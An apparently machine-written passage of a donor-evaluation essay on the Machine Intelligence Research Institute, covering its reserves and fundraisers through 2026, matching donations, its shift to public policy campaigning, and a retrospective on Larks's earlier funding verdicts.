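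The objection about secrecy mostly no longer applies, since anyone can read the book and the draft agreement. Meetings with officials are still private, but few donors would expect transcripts. It is harder than before to judge whether others would do the same work without MIRI. In 2016 a donor could ask whether anyone else would have proved a theorem. Now that many people warn about AI, a donor has to estimate how much MIRI adds to what officials and voters would have heard anyway.

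Donors also have to decide whether public campaigning is good at all. As late as 2021, Larks thought that policy outreach to the general population probably did more harm than good. A donor who agrees would count a bestseller's wide readership against it. But Larks argued for waiting because leading AI researchers had to be convinced first. By 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This weakens the case for waiting, although signing the statement didn't mean supporting a halt.

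In the EA Forum discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a donor asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organisations, which had to answer such questions to get money from donors who care about effectiveness. Larks had already complained in 2016 that nobody compared MIRI with the alternatives. A MIRI employee replied to the donor in a personal capacity.

MIRI had gone six years without a fundraiser. It planned one for 2024 but cancelled it after finding that it had just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024).

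| Year | Spending | Reserves | Donations sought or received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $7.7m | about $13.4m | No formal fundraiser |
| 2021 | about $7.5m | about $30m | No fundraiser |
| 2022 | about $5.4m | no figure | No fundraiser |
| 2024 | no exact figure | just over two years of spending | Fundraiser cancelled |
| 2025 | about $7.1m | about $10m before the fundraiser | $3.4m raised towards a target of $6m |
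| 2026 | about $8m expected | roughly tripled | $12.9m from two donors |

These reserves let MIRI change its purpose without first persuading donors. It had about $30 million in late 2021 and spent about $5.4 million in 2022, so it probably still had much of the money when it turned to policy in 2023. Some people who had given to a research institute therefore helped pay for a public campaign. Larks had warned that large reserves could let a charity go astray, and whether MIRI did depends on one's view of the campaign.

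The 2025 fundraiser was the first large test of whether donors supported the new work. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest backer in 2021 was the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, added $1.6 million in matching funds. New donors outnumbered returning ones by 195 to 155, but returning donors gave 62% of the money.

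The matching offer looks like the genuine kind that Larks had been willing to use, because MIRI would receive the grant only if other donors matched it. MIRI's first count in January was just over $1.6 million, so people who gave on the last day had good reason to think their donations were bringing in matching money.

Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the $6 million target, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. If the anonymous donor would have filled a gap of any size, unmatched donations in December mostly reduced the amount that donor had to give. Small donors couldn't have known this at the time.

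Donors do know about these gifts for the 2026 giving season. Together with the $10 million that MIRI expected to have left, the gifts come to about $26 million, before subtracting what it has spent since. That would cover more than three years of spending at $8 million a year. By Larks's standard of eighteen months, MIRI doesn't urgently need a small donation. Someone who wants MIRI to grow much faster could still disagree, since it aims for two years of reserves and thought its budget could exceed $10 million.

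### Were the earlier verdicts right?

The 2016 verdict depended on whether AI would develop in a way that made MIRI's mathematics useful. Larks had worried that larger neural networks might be enough to produce advanced AI, and later evidence has made that seem more likely. Bourgon wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some people at MIRI think that dangerous AI might need few new algorithms or none. He also said that alignment research, including MIRI's own, had made little progress compared with what was needed.

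Researchers later built on the results that Larks praised. MIRI's Abram Demski developed ideas from *Logical Induction* in *Radical Probabilism*, which argues that a reasoner should be able to change its beliefs by thinking as well as by observing. Larks enjoyed it in 2020 but wasn't sure what to conclude, because Demski was comparing a fully specified theory with a partly hypothetical one. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* announced a later version of Critch's work on programs that cooperate by proof. In 2025, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* returned to the problem of agents predicting one another. Larks also quoted a citation count by Riedel and Deibel that ranked MIRI third in technical AI safety for 2016 to 2020.

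People who cared about these questions cited the work and proved further theorems from it, but that doesn't show that it made any real AI system safer. Larks's judgement that the results were original has held up better than the hope that they would matter in practice.

Larks refused in 2018 mainly because donors could see so little, and would have refused even if the secret project had succeeded. The project later failed, which makes the refusal easier to misjudge, but Larks never predicted the failure.

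The failure also doesn't show that the people who donated were unreasonable. Suppose that in 2018 one donor gave the project a 10% chance of success and another gave it 2%, so they expected failure with probabilities of 90% and 98%. Because both thought failure very likely, someone who had considered the two donors equally likely to be right should now favour the second only slightly, at 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90) ≈ 52%.

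MIRI's later behaviour is better evidence about the risk of charlatans that worried Larks. It admitted the failure publicly, held no formal fundraiser that winter, and said it would make its case to donors once its plans were firmer. A group that only wanted donors' money would have had little reason to do this, especially since outsiders couldn't have discovered the failure. MIRI was also financially secure enough to be candid, as Open Philanthropy had provided $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million it received in 2020.

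It is also hard to say what Larks's money achieved elsewhere. Larks favoured CHAI from 2018 to 2020, partly because it seemed able to use more funding. By the end of 2021 CHAI had about $11 million, enough for roughly six years, and had spent much less than planned because of the pandemic. Some of the money that donors gave to CHAI instead of MIRI may therefore have gone unspent during those years.
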